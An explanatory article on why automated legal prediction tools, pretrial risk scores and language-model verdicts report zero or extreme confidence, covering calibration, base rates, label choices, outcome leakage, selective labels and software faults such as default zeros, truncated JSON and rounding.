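# Calibration failures in automated legal judgments: why a system reports zero or extreme confidence, and how to detect it

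## What a confidence score is and what calibration means

Courts, lawyers and researchers use software to predict how a court will rule, to rate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date and, more recently, to write whole verdicts. Many of these systems also report a confidence score, which estimates how likely the output is to be right or how likely a given outcome is. Calibration is how closely these scores match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the rulings it scores at 80% turn out as predicted. Poorly calibrated scores mislead the people who rely on them, even if the rulings are often correct. Calibration fails most obviously when a system reports 0% for every case, or nearly 100% for cases that a lawyer would call open.

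### Three kinds of system

An outcome predictor estimates how a court will decide. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, who works at the legal software company JudicialMind, tested several on decided cases from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which rules on complaints against European states. The task was to predict whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights in each of 1,000 cases. For a sample of 200, two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read the paragraphs of facts and returned a probability of violation between 0 and 1. A much simpler program used only which words occur in the facts. Research of this kind is about a decade old. *The Judge Variable* (2025) recounts that Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy in 2016 on 584 cases, half of them violations. Critics objected to the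 small sample and the lack of reproducibility, and got lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to larger sets.

A risk score concerns the defendant's future conduct. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed, uses nine facts about a person's age, charge and record to rate three risks before trial: missing court, a new arrest, and a new violent arrest. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) lists the points for missing court: one for a pending charge, one for a prior conviction, one for a missed court date more than two years ago, and either two for a single missed date in the past two years or four for more than one. The PSA converts the total, from 0 to 7, into a group from 1 to 6. Someone with a pending charge and one recent missed date has three points, which puts them in group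 4.

The newest kind is a general-purpose language model asked for a verdict. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law from recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression. The model had to write a legal assessment and then answer yes or no to whether the state had violated Article 10 of the Convention. A user who also wants a probability can ask the model for one. This number is called a stated confidence, and the model generates it as text, like the rest of its answer.

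### What courts allow

Courts differ in how close they let such tools come to a decision, and England and Wales set a strict limit. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, issued on 9 October 2026, accepts AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Under the statement, as Scottish Legal News reported in *England* (2026), AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. The pilots listed in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) covered summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies and similar tasks, none of which requires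 predicting who will win.

Brazil allows AI a more direct role in rulings. Its courts had about 84 million active cases in 2023, and several have built their own language-model tools. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes ASSIS, a tool at the Rio de Janeiro State Court that drafts decisions from the case file when a judge asks for them. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge and sat on the working group behind the current rules, which the National Council of Justice issued as a resolution in March 2025. The rules still forbid judges to ask a generative model what the outcome should be, and they require human review before any generated text enters a decision. They also ban predicting reoffending from personality traits or behavioural profiling.

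Risk scores are routine in parts of the United States. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts use the PSA. The score's purpose varies from place to place. Judges in Multnomah County, Oregon, use it only to set how closely to monitor a person they release, not to decide whether to detain someone.

### Calibration

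Write Y = 1 if the outcome in question occurs, say a finding of violation, and Y = 0 if it does not. A system is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p.

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, the outcome occurs in a share p of the cases that receive that score. If eight out of ten cases with a score of 0.8 end in a violation, score and frequency agree. If only five do, the system looks overconfident at that level, and if all ten do, it looks underconfident. Ten cases are too few to be sure, because the definition concerns long-run frequencies, which any test on real data can only estimate. Even with perfect calibration, only about 30% of such batches of ten would contain exactly eight violations.

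A single case therefore cannot show that a score of 0.8 is wrong. If a case with that score ends without a violation, it may be one of the two in ten expected to end that way. Lovins and Magnuson likewise caution judges that the PSA predicts patterns among groups of people, not the actual probability that a particular person will miss court.

The definition also requires a score meant as a probability, which a PSA group is not. "Group 6" can't be checked for calibration until someone attaches a percentage to it, and a percentage that is accurate in one place may not be accurate in another. In the New Mexico data, which cover 10,872 felony cases from two districts, 10.0% of defendants with the lowest score and 51.5% of those with the highest missed a court date. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the rates were 14.5% and 43.2%. The two studies are not quite comparable, because Multnomah includes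 misdemeanours and counts a missed date only if it led to a bench warrant. Still, a chart that converted groups into percentages using the New Mexico figures would understate the risk of the lowest group in Multnomah County and overstate that of the highest, even though higher groups missed court more often in both places.

### Discrimination

Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is the degree to which cases that turn out one way score higher than cases that turn out the other, whatever the absolute size of the scores. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many legal studies shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the outcome occurred has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lovins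 and Magnuson found an AUROC of 0.633 for missed court dates in Multnomah County. They say most criminal justice tools fall between 0.60 and 0.70.

A system can have either property without the other. Suppose that 90% of a court's cases end in a violation. The proportion of cases with a given outcome is called the base rate. A system that outputs 90% for every case, without reading any of them, is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 end in a violation. But it cannot tell cases apart. Every pair of cases is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The base rate in Saka's set of 1,000 cases was close to the one in this example, at 89.8%.

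Scores can also rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a system gives every violation a score of 0.02 and every other case 0.01. Its AUROC is 1, but 0.02 is an absurd probability for cases that are all violations. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure errors that leave the order unchanged. Saka's experiments show a milder case. Claude Opus 4.8's own probabilities for the 200 sampled cases had an AUROC of 0.830 and an expected calibration error (the average gap between score and observed frequency) of 0.158. When Saka instead ran the model's paragraph-by-paragraph scores through a chain of formulas for combining evidence, the AUROC was 0.816, hardly different given the size of the sample, but the expected calibration error rose to 0.457.

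Vendors' validation reports tend to cover only ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judicial risk tools, cite AUROC values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments and note that very few validation studies report any calibration metric. Knowing that a tool has an AUROC of 0.70 does not tell a reader whether outcomes it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

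Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor substitute for either measure when the base rate is far from one half. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Raina and colleagues tried three ways of instructing the language model GPT-5.4 and scored its verdicts on 22 cases. Two of the three reached 77% accuracy, the same as a program that always answers "violation", and the third got one more case right. The 77% figure is therefore no evidence of skill, though 22 cases are too few to show that the model has none.

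### Base rates and log-odds

The base rate is a sensible starting estimate before anyone looks at the particular case, and it varies by setting. Severson and colleagues analysed two New Mexico districts, which had court appearance rates of 65.0% and 78.9%. The base rate also depends on how researchers select cases. Saka's 200-case sample contained 100 violations and 100 non-violations by design, so its base rate was 50%. A system that always outputs 90% is calibrated on a docket where nine in ten cases are violations and 40 points too high on Saka's sample, although its AUROC is 0.5 on both.

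To follow how evidence moves an estimate away from the base rate, it helps to change scales. The odds of an outcome are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is at its simplest in this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the outcome will occur, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome will not occur. Saka's base rate of 89.8% is equivalent to odds of about 8.8 to 1. A fact that is twice as common in violation cases as in non-violation cases doubles the odds to 17.6 to 1, or 94.6%. A fact that is 8.8 times as common in non-violation cases lowers the estimate to 50%.

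Many models use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Score | Odds | Log-odds | Misses if calibrated | Likelihood ratio needed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 | – |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 1 in 100 | 11 |
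| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 |

Raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes slightly more evidence than raising it from 50% to 90%, even though the change is less than one percentage point and easy to read as rounding. The system needs new evidence that is about ten times as probable under one outcome as under the other, in addition to everything that brought it to 99%. Few individual facts in a contested case favor one outcome that strongly.

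### Why 0 and 1 differ from every other score

Extending the table to 0.9999 and beyond would add about 2.3 to the log-odds with each extra 9, but the probability would never reach 1. At a probability of 1, the odds are 1 divided by 0 and the log-odds are infinite. At 0, the log-odds are negative infinity. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by likelihood ratios, so if the starting odds and every ratio are finite and above zero, the result is too, however much evidence the file contains. Only evidence that could not occur under one of the two outcomes gives a ratio of zero or infinity. But someone has to put that impossibility into the model, and it is hard to name a fact that could never appear in a case the applicant goes on to lose, because clerks misrecord facts and courts depart from their own practice.

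Under Bayes' rule, new evidence cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a system gives a violation a probability of 0.999, then receives evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if there was no violation. The odds of a violation fall from 999 to 1 to roughly even, and the score drops to about 50%. If the score had been exactly 1, even evidence a million times stronger would not have changed it. A score of 0 is also permanent, because zero times any finite ratio is zero. Statisticians therefore advise using 1 only for logical truths and 0 only for contradictions, which they call Cromwell's rule. Under this rule, a system can assign 1 to "the court will either find a violation or not" but not to "the court will find a violation".

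Calibration is also stricter at the ends of the scale. A calibrated system that scores 100 cases at 0.99 should get about one of them wrong. At a score of 1 it can have no misses, so a single contrary case shows that the system is miscalibrated. The evidence in a case cannot justify an exact 0 or 1, so such a score in a system's logs needs another explanation. The display may have rounded the score, the field may hold a default value because no one filled it in, or a designer may have built the model to treat some outcome as impossible.

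## Deciding what the score refers to and what counts as a correct ruling

Before testing a score, the tester has to define the event it predicts precisely enough that two people reading the court's decision would agree on whether it happened. "Violation" alone is too vague. Saka's systems predicted a violation of any article, while Raina and colleagues asked only about Article 10. If the Court rejects a free-speech complaint but finds that the applicant's trial was unfair, the case counts as a violation in Saka's test but not in Raina's, so a score of 0.95 in the first and 0.05 in the second could both be good forecasts.

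A single judgment can decide several claims. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal judgments, which decided 33,158 claims in total. A worker may win on unpaid wages and lose on discrimination, so a score such as "claimant wins: 0.7" is ambiguous unless it specifies the claim.

### Reading the number beside a verdict

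The number next to a verdict may be the probability of one named outcome, such as a violation, whatever the verdict is. It may instead be the system's confidence in the verdict it chose, or an estimate of the share of experts who would agree with it. These numbers can differ widely for the same case. If a court will almost certainly rule for the applicant but a third of lawyers think it should not, a good system might put the probability of a violation at 0.95 and expert agreement at 0.67.

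A common misreading starts with a screen that shows the verdict "no violation" and, beside it, "violation: 0.02". Someone who takes 0.02 as confidence in the verdict will conclude that the system is 2% sure of its own ruling. But the number is the probability of a violation, so the probability of the verdict on the screen is 1 − 0.02, or 98%. When there are two possible outcomes and the system picks the more probable one,

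confidence in the verdict = the larger of p and 1 − p,

which can never be below 0.5.

Mistaking the probability of a violation for confidence in the verdict can ruin a calibration test. Suppose 100 cases carry the score "violation: 0.02" and two of them end in a violation. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a tester who makes this mistake will compare 2% confidence with 98% accuracy, find an error of 96 points, and perhaps "correct" scores that needed no correction.

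Grouping the scores by verdict usually shows what they refer to. If they give the probability of a violation, the scores for "no violation" verdicts lie below the cut-off and the scores for "violation" verdicts lie above it. If they give confidence in the verdict, both groups lie above 0.5. A programmer may also have used the probability of the wrong class, so that high scores go with the opposite outcome and a system with an AUROC of 0.83 appears to have one of 0.17. An AUROC that far below 0.5 on a large set of cases almost always means a swapped label, because a system needs information about the outcomes to rank them so consistently backwards.

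The 0.5 rule fails when the cut-off is not 0.5. If a court flags everyone with at least a 20% risk of missing a hearing, a defendant with a score of 0.25 is "high risk" even though the system gives a 75% chance that they will appear. The rule also fails when there are more than two outcomes. Watson and colleagues sorted claims into wins, losses and other results, so the most probable outcome could have a probability just over one third.

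### Choosing the reference answer

Calibration compares scores with a reference answer, and the same scores can be calibrated against one reference and not against another.

| Reference answer | What a calibrated 80% means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The court's decision | The court ruled that way in 80% of such cases | Courts make mistakes, and settled cases have no ruling |
| The result after appeal | The ruling that finally stood went that way in 80% | Few cases go to appeal, and those few are not typical |
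| An expert rubric | 80% of such answers met the experts' standard | The result depends on the pass mark |
| A panel's votes | On average, 80% of the judges voted that way | A divided panel still gives a single ruling |

The court's decision is the easiest standard of correctness to obtain, and using it makes the score a forecast of what judges will do, whether or not they are right. The records still need checking, because *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) reports inconsistent information about violations in roughly 2% of its training cases, which came from Strasbourg judgments. An error rate of that size matters most at the ends of the scale, where a system that was always right at a score of 1 would appear to be right only 98% of the time. Errors can also come from the marking. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), a test built from European court registries,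 reports that an earlier release marked Czech answers wrong if they contained accents, which understated accuracy on one task by up to 90 points. A tester who finds a case whose recorded outcome contradicts a score of 0.99 should therefore read the judgment before concluding that the score is wrong.

An appeal can replace the first ruling with a different one. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears many of the cases, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) took the Grand Chamber's rulings as the reference. Their data on the right to a fair trial had only 191 Grand Chamber cases, so they had to decide how to treat the 5,902 Chamber cases. They trained the same type of classifier under nine rules for handling the Chamber cases. One rule kept the Chamber's ruling, another dropped Chamber cases,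 a third labelled a case a violation if any judge had voted for one, and a fourth kept only unanimous cases.

For one fairly ordinary case, the average score for a violation was 0.93 under the any-judge rule and 0.02 under the unanimous-only rule, although the facts and the classifier design were the same. An extreme score can therefore result from a labelling decision that the user never sees. The experiment cannot show which rule is best, because all the classifiers predicted poorly and only 34 Grand Chamber cases were available for testing.

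A rubric suits systems that write out a legal assessment, because a model can reach the right result through bad reasoning. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics in which experts set out the steps a sound answer should contain, and notes that the manual work makes large tests difficult. Using a rubric to measure calibration also requires a pass mark. If the mark is seven points out of ten, a confidence score of 80% should mean that 80% of answers with that score get at least seven. If the mark is raised to nine, fewer answers count as correct, and the same confidence scores look overconfident.

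### Judges and experts who disagree

A ruling doesn't show how close the vote was. A panel that splits 4–3 in favour of a violation gives the same ruling as a unanimous one. A tester could instead compare scores with the share of votes for a violation, which is 57% for the split panel and 100% for the unanimous one. But a system that matched the vote shares perfectly would be miscalibrated when tested against the rulings. Every case it scored at 57% would have a majority for a violation and therefore end in one, so the score would be 43 points too low.

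Xu and colleagues measured both kinds of calibration. They extracted the vote on each article that the applicant had invoked in about 11,000 cases, which gave 17,604 case-article pairs. About 7% of the pairs had a split vote. They trained a classifier on the older cases and tested it on 1,463 unanimous and 112 split pairs from the newest cases. The expected calibration error against the Court's rulings was 23.3 points on unanimous pairs and 29.9 on split ones. The average distance between the score and the share of judges voting for a violation was 25.1 points on unanimous pairs and 41.0 on split ones.

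They then tried temperature scaling, a correction that in this case pulled the scores towards the middle. It cut the calibration error over all pairs from 23.8 points to 3.0, but increased the distance from the votes from 26.2 points to 36.6, because most panels are unanimous and the corrected scores were further from 0 and 1. Training the classifier on vote shares instead of rulings reduced the distance for split pairs only from 41.0 points to 40.7. A vendor could truthfully call the corrected scores well calibrated even though they are a poor guide to how contested a case was.

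Lawyers who label test data disagree as well. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) paired passages from French court decisions with articles of the Civil Code and asked whether the court had applied the article without citing it. Two legally trained annotators labelled all 1,015 pairs and disagreed on 339, which a third annotator decided. The best classifier, a combination of four models, had an expected calibration error of 0.15 on the agreed pairs and 0.30 on the disputed ones. All ten classifiers had higher calibration error on the disputed pairs, by 0.09 to 0.17.

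Part of this gap arises because the third annotator, who settled the disputes, answered "no" to 92.6% of them. Only 25 of the 339 disputed pairs therefore count as "yes", compared with 425 of the 676 agreed pairs. A classifier that cannot distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones gives both groups similar scores, which will be much too high for the disputed group. Among pairs that the best classifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9, the final answer was "yes" for 98% of the agreed ones and 38% of the disputed ones. For the two groups combined, the figure is about 88% and the average score is about 85%, so a test that pooled them would show almost no miscalibration in that score range.

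The pairs were also unusually hard. The team kept only those that OpenAI's o3 model had marked "yes", so every "no" in the set is a case that o3 got wrong. The result also depends on whose labels are used. The first annotator answered "yes" to 50% of the pairs and the second to 67%, while 44% of the final labels are "yes". Scores calibrated to the second annotator would be 23 points too high, on average, against the final labels. Keeping each expert's answers as well as the final label lets a tester report calibration separately for disputed cases.

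### Test cases that give the answer away

A real forecast can use only what someone could know before the ruling. Researchers seldom have the parties' filings, so most take the facts from the published judgment. Courts usually finalise the facts when they decide the case, as Liu, Tong and colleagues point out in *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024), and a judge may choose and word them to fit the result. In the paper's test on 657 Chinese civil cases, the language model GPT-4o predicted whether the court would accept each claim. It was right 55.8% of the time when it read the judge's facts and 50.7% when it read the parties' evidence. The difference was larger when the defendant submitted no evidence (61.5% against 50.3%).

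The judge's reasoning reveals more about the outcome. In *AnnoCaseLaw*, Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) split American appeal judgments on negligence into parts. GPT-4o scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1, when given the facts and the history of the case, and 0.70 when also given the precedents and the court's application of the law. Sesodia and colleagues warn that even the fact sections in a widely used set of Strasbourg cases often reveal the outcome. Saka's systems also read facts from decided Strasbourg cases, so their results may be better than they would be on pending complaints.

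A few words can sometimes reveal how a case was decided. In the test set that Watson and colleagues used, human experts marked 25.6% of the claims as containing language that revealed the outcome. The team also had a language model review the 5,000 three-word sequences that its simpler classifiers used, and the model flagged 200 as suspicious, including "respondents failed to". A classifier given only those 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than doctoral students in employment law who had read the full summaries.

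Phrases like these can also push scores to the ends of the scale. Suppose "the claimant failed to establish" is 200 times as common in summaries of lost claims as in summaries of successful ones. Starting from even odds, that phrase alone raises the probability of a loss to 99.5%, and the score is nearly always right in testing. Then a lawyer uses the system on a live dispute, and the phrase comes from the employer's written response, where it may appear whether or not the employer goes on to win. The system still reports 99.5%, even though the phrase is now almost no evidence that the claimant will lose.

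When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the classifier, performance hardly fell. This suggests that the summaries contain useful information besides the leaks, but the list of phrases was rough. On a sample of 30, a law professor agreed with the language model's classification only 53% of the time, so some giveaways probably remained and may explain part of the retrained classifier's success.

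Ovcharov recommends two checks for tests built from court registries. The first is to search the input for the names of the possible answers, which requires no model. On a task that asked whether a Dutch document was a judgment or an opinion, this search was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second check is to mask those names and run the models again, which lowered one model's accuracy from 100% to 52%. On a French task that asked for the outcome of a case from the facts alone, the keyword search did no better than always giving the most common answer. That rules out answers stated outright in the text, but not subtler wording like that in the tribunal summaries. To check a confidence score, the tester can mask suspicious phrases in the cases scored at 0.99 and see how many still score 0.99.

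Published rulings can also leak because a language model may have read them during training. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on choosing the correct holding of a cited case from five options. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74.4% of the time when it saw only the citation, compared with 20% for guessing. But replacing the names and citations in the full passages with invented ones lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.2 points for the least affected models, so those models did not need to recognise the case to answer.

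Those figures measure accuracy. The evidence on confidence is thinner and comes from outside law. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested language models on general forecasting questions. Every model with enough questions for a comparison was more accurate on those whose answers became known before its training data ended. Two of them, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, also gave significantly more extreme probabilities on these questions. A legal system that has memorized outcomes could likewise report 99% confidence and be right throughout the test, but it would have no memorized outcome to draw on in a pending case. The best protection is to test on rulings issued after the model's training data ended. Changing the names in older cases is second best, since distinctive facts can still identify a famous case.

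### Outcomes that no one can observe

Risk scores used in bail decisions cannot be checked against outcomes for every defendant. If a judge detains someone, no one finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime on release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A tester can check the scores of released defendants, but good calibration among them may not extend to those whom judges detained.

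Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 defendants a 30% chance of missing court. Judges release 700 of them, and 210 of those, or 30%, fail to appear. If none of the 300 detained defendants would have missed court, the true rate for the whole group is 21%. If all of them would have, it is 51%. The score could therefore be anywhere from nine points too high to 21 points too low, and narrowing that range requires assumptions beyond the data.

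Court records can make a misleading score look correct. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the cases in which a judge had denied bail had a recorded failure to appear, because the defendants were in jail. A model trained on these records unchanged can learn that defendants who are denied bail almost always come to court. A near-zero risk score for such a defendant would match the data but would not measure the risk of failing to appear if released. The same problem affects defendants who had not paid their bail in full, most of whom also stayed in jail.

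Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling these cases:

- Keep the recorded outcomes, which assumes that detained defendants would have appeared anyway.
- Count every detained defendant as a failure to appear, which assumes that the judges were always right.
- Leave detained defendants out, which assumes that judges detain people at random.
- Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them. This assumes that everyone had some chance of release and that the data include everything that influenced the judge.
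- Give each detained defendant an outcome based on the most similar released ones, which assumes that the recorded facts capture the similarities that matter.

The choice among these methods changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did, although reweighting gave almost the same results as leaving detained defendants out. No one can verify the assumptions from the records. The first two methods give doubtful predictions, but their results can serve as lower and upper bounds, as in the example of the 1,000 defendants.

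Reweighting assumes that every defendant has a real chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is unreasonable when judges are themselves predicting the outcome. If all judges detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to give more weight to. Judges also notice things that the data leave out, so two defendants with the same record and score may differ in a way that was obvious in the courtroom. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates for the unseen outcomes may then be badly biased.

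Differences between judges partly solve this problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues used courts that assigned cases to judges at random. Under random assignment, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average, so the lenient judges' records show what happens when courts release people whom a stricter judge would have detained. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants who have a score of 30%, and 288 miss court. The true rate for all 1,000 must be between 28.8% and 38.8%, a range of ten points instead of 30. The remaining uncertainty comes from the defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, for whom Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate results under different assumptions.

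Even a randomised trial of the score leaves some outcomes unobserved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise. When a judge set cash bail, the researchers could not observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signed promise.

Even for released defendants, the record may not contain the event of interest. Many validation studies use rearrest or a new conviction as a proxy for reoffending, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that the number on record depends partly on police resources. A score calibrated to rearrest in a heavily policed district may overestimate the chance of rearrest in a district with fewer patrols, even if people there commit just as many crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more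 confidence in studies of missed court dates, because records of missed dates depend less on local policing.

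## Zero or constant values caused by software and settings

After settling which event a score refers to, the tester should inspect the scores before computing any measure of calibration. Software writes some zeros because a field was empty, an answer broke off or rounding removed the digits, and these look the same as zeros the system estimated. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 cases have a 0 in place of a missing score, and that 60% of those 120 end in a violation. Even if the other 880 scores are perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error is 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072, all of it from cases the system never scored.

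### Inspecting the raw values

The inspection needs the scores as the system stored them, with all their digits. Screens round, and some spreadsheet exports fill blanks with zeros. With the original file, the tester can:

- draw a histogram of all the scores
- count the exact 0s, the exact 1s and the empty fields, each separately
- count the distinct values and list the most common ones
- repeat these counts by date, software version and length of the case file
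- read the raw output behind each zero, or behind a random sample if there are thousands.

A system that estimates very low probabilities for some cases will usually also produce scores such as 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02. If the histogram has a tall bar at exactly 0 and nothing between it and 0.05, the zeros probably aren't estimates.

Most statistical models give nearly as many distinct scores as there are cases. If every case has the same score, the cause is probably a default or a setting. If the only scores are 0 and 1, someone may have stored the verdict in place of the score. If there are 101 distinct scores, they are probably whole percentages. A system can also have few distinct values by design, as with the Public Safety Assessment, which has only six groups.

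Constant values other than zero are just as suspect. For example, a program might read the first number in a language model's answer as the confidence score. If every answer begins by discussing Article 10, the program may record a confidence of 10% for every case. Only the raw answers would show where the 10 came from. A system that keeps the scores but deletes the answers is much harder to test, because the tester has to run the cases again and the fault may not reappear.

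### Confidence below 1/k

Confidence values can be checked without knowing how the cases were decided. If a system assigns probabilities to k possible outcomes and picks the most likely one, its confidence in that pick must be at least 1/k. The k probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/k, and the largest cannot be below the average. The minimum is therefore 0.5 with two outcomes and one third with three.

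When a system chooses the more probable of two verdicts, its confidence in that verdict should be at least 0.5, the value that represents complete uncertainty. A confidence of 0 therefore doesn't indicate extreme doubt. It may be a missing value, or it may belong to another scale or refer to another event. A confidence of 0.3 also fails this check, but it looks more plausible and is easier to overlook.

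The tester has to count k correctly. A system that judges ten articles of the Convention separately makes ten yes-or-no decisions, so k is 2 for each article and the minimum is 0.5, not 0.1.

A language model's stated confidence may not agree with a set of probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw answer contains "confidence: 0", the value isn't missing, but the model may have understood the question differently, for example as asking how strong the applicant's case is. Passing a check for this agreement proves little, because a program that fills every gap with 0.5 will always pass.

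### Missing values stored as zero

Some software deliberately uses 0 as a sentinel value, meaning that there is no score. Google Cloud's speech recognition service, which can transcribe recorded hearings, has a confidence field that runs from 0.0 to 1.0. According to its documentation, the default of 0.0 means that the service did not set a confidence. The service sets the field only for its top transcript, and users should not rely on getting a value even there.

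Treating these zeros as estimates gives misleading results. Suppose the service returns three versions of a witness's sentence, the first with a confidence of 0.92 and the other two with 0.0. The average is 0.31, which suggests a poor recording, but the service rated only the first version, and rated it highly. Unset fields can be detected by reading the field's documentation and then checking where the zeros occur. If every second and third version has a 0 and no first version does, the zeros are unset fields.

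Software can also turn a missing score into 0 without anyone having chosen that convention. Protocol Buffers, a widely used format for passing data between programs, reads an ordinary number field as 0 if the sender left it out, unless the programmer has declared the field optional. A database column with a default of 0 has the same effect, as does analysis code that replaces blanks with zeros to stop a calculation from failing. A score can pass through all three between the model and a judge's screen, and once the first has replaced a missing score with 0, later steps can't distinguish it from a real score of 0.

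The surest way to test whether the software turns missing scores into zeros is to remove the score from one case and send that case through the whole chain. If a 0 comes out, missing scores and real zeros are recorded the same way, so every 0 in the records is ambiguous. The remedy is to store a status such as "scored", "not scored" or "failed" in a separate field.

### Truncated answers and parsing failures

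Systems built on language models can also produce zeros because a program has to extract the score from generated text. An engineer's account from May 2026, *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero*, traces one such failure in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. Legal software that scores claims or documents in batches could fail in the same way.

One Sunday the daily scan scored a couple of dozen items and marked none as relevant. The model had reached its maximum answer length and stopped in the middle of a string. Its answer was in JSON, a format that nests labelled values inside one another, and the closing brackets were missing. A repair function collected whatever label-value pairs it could find, at any depth, into a flat list. The labels came from the inner level, so the next program found no item identifiers and gave every item a score of 0. Each step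 had returned data of the expected type, so there was no error message.

Suppose a system asks a model to score 24 employment claims and give reasons, with each claim under its own number. The answer breaks off during the reasons for the ninth claim. The repair function keeps labels such as "score" and "reasons" but loses the claim numbers, so the next program records 0 for all 24 claims, including the eight the model had finished.

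When this failure occurs, every claim from the same answer gets a 0. These zeros are likely to be more common in long cases, because more claims and longer reasons use up the limit sooner. Many language-model services report why an answer ended, and a report that it reached the length limit confirms the cause. If the service doesn't report this, a tester can compare the length of each answer with the limit.

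At Loud Camel, the same kind of failure appeared in a second part of the software two days later and in a third the day after that. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* recommends two changes. The repair function should return either nothing or the part of the answer that was complete, and never values from an inner level as if they belonged to the outer one. Before assigning any default, the program that reads the result should check that the labels match the identifiers it requested, and warn if they don't. Both checks can run as ordinary software tests, without calling the model. Raising the length limit would make the failure rarer but would not prevent it.

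An answer can also be complete but in a form the program cannot read. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, studied failures in 5,400 classifications of election misinformation by language models. Prompts that included worked examples, a common way to improve a model's answers, produced 38 times as many failures as prompts without them. Simple parsing problems accounted for 70.8% of the failures. The ratio may not carry over to law, but a routine change to a prompt can evidently cause many failures unrelated to how hard the cases are.

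These failures were visible because they appeared as "Inconclusive". A system that recorded a 0 instead would seem to have become very sure that the posts were not misinformation. To check a legal system for this problem, testers can plot the share of zeros by date and mark every change of prompt or model. If the share jumps from 1% to 15% on the day of a new prompt, they should compare raw answers from before and after the change. Refusals can cause the same jump, since they usually contain no score to extract.

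### Scales, rounding and number formats

Two programs may also use different scales. If a screen is designed for percentages from 0 to 100 and receives 0.87, it will show 0.87%, or 1% after rounding. A score of 0.42 will round to 0%, and no score will appear above 1%. The reverse error produces extreme confidence, because a program that caps scores at 1 may turn 35, 60 and 87 all into 1.

The largest value in the raw file usually reveals a mix-up of scales, such as a maximum of 0.98 in a field labelled "per cent". The mix-up is harder to detect in language model output, because the same model may write 0.9 in one answer and 90 in the next. A bare 1 could then mean 1% or 100%, and only the surrounding text can show which.

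A system can report a confidence of 0 or 1 because its software stores the score in a field that holds only whole numbers. Some software drops everything after the decimal point, so 0.97 becomes 0. Other software rounds to the nearest whole number, so 0.97 becomes 1 and 0.42 becomes 0. In both cases the tester can't recover the original score from the stored value, and has to find an earlier copy or run the cases again.

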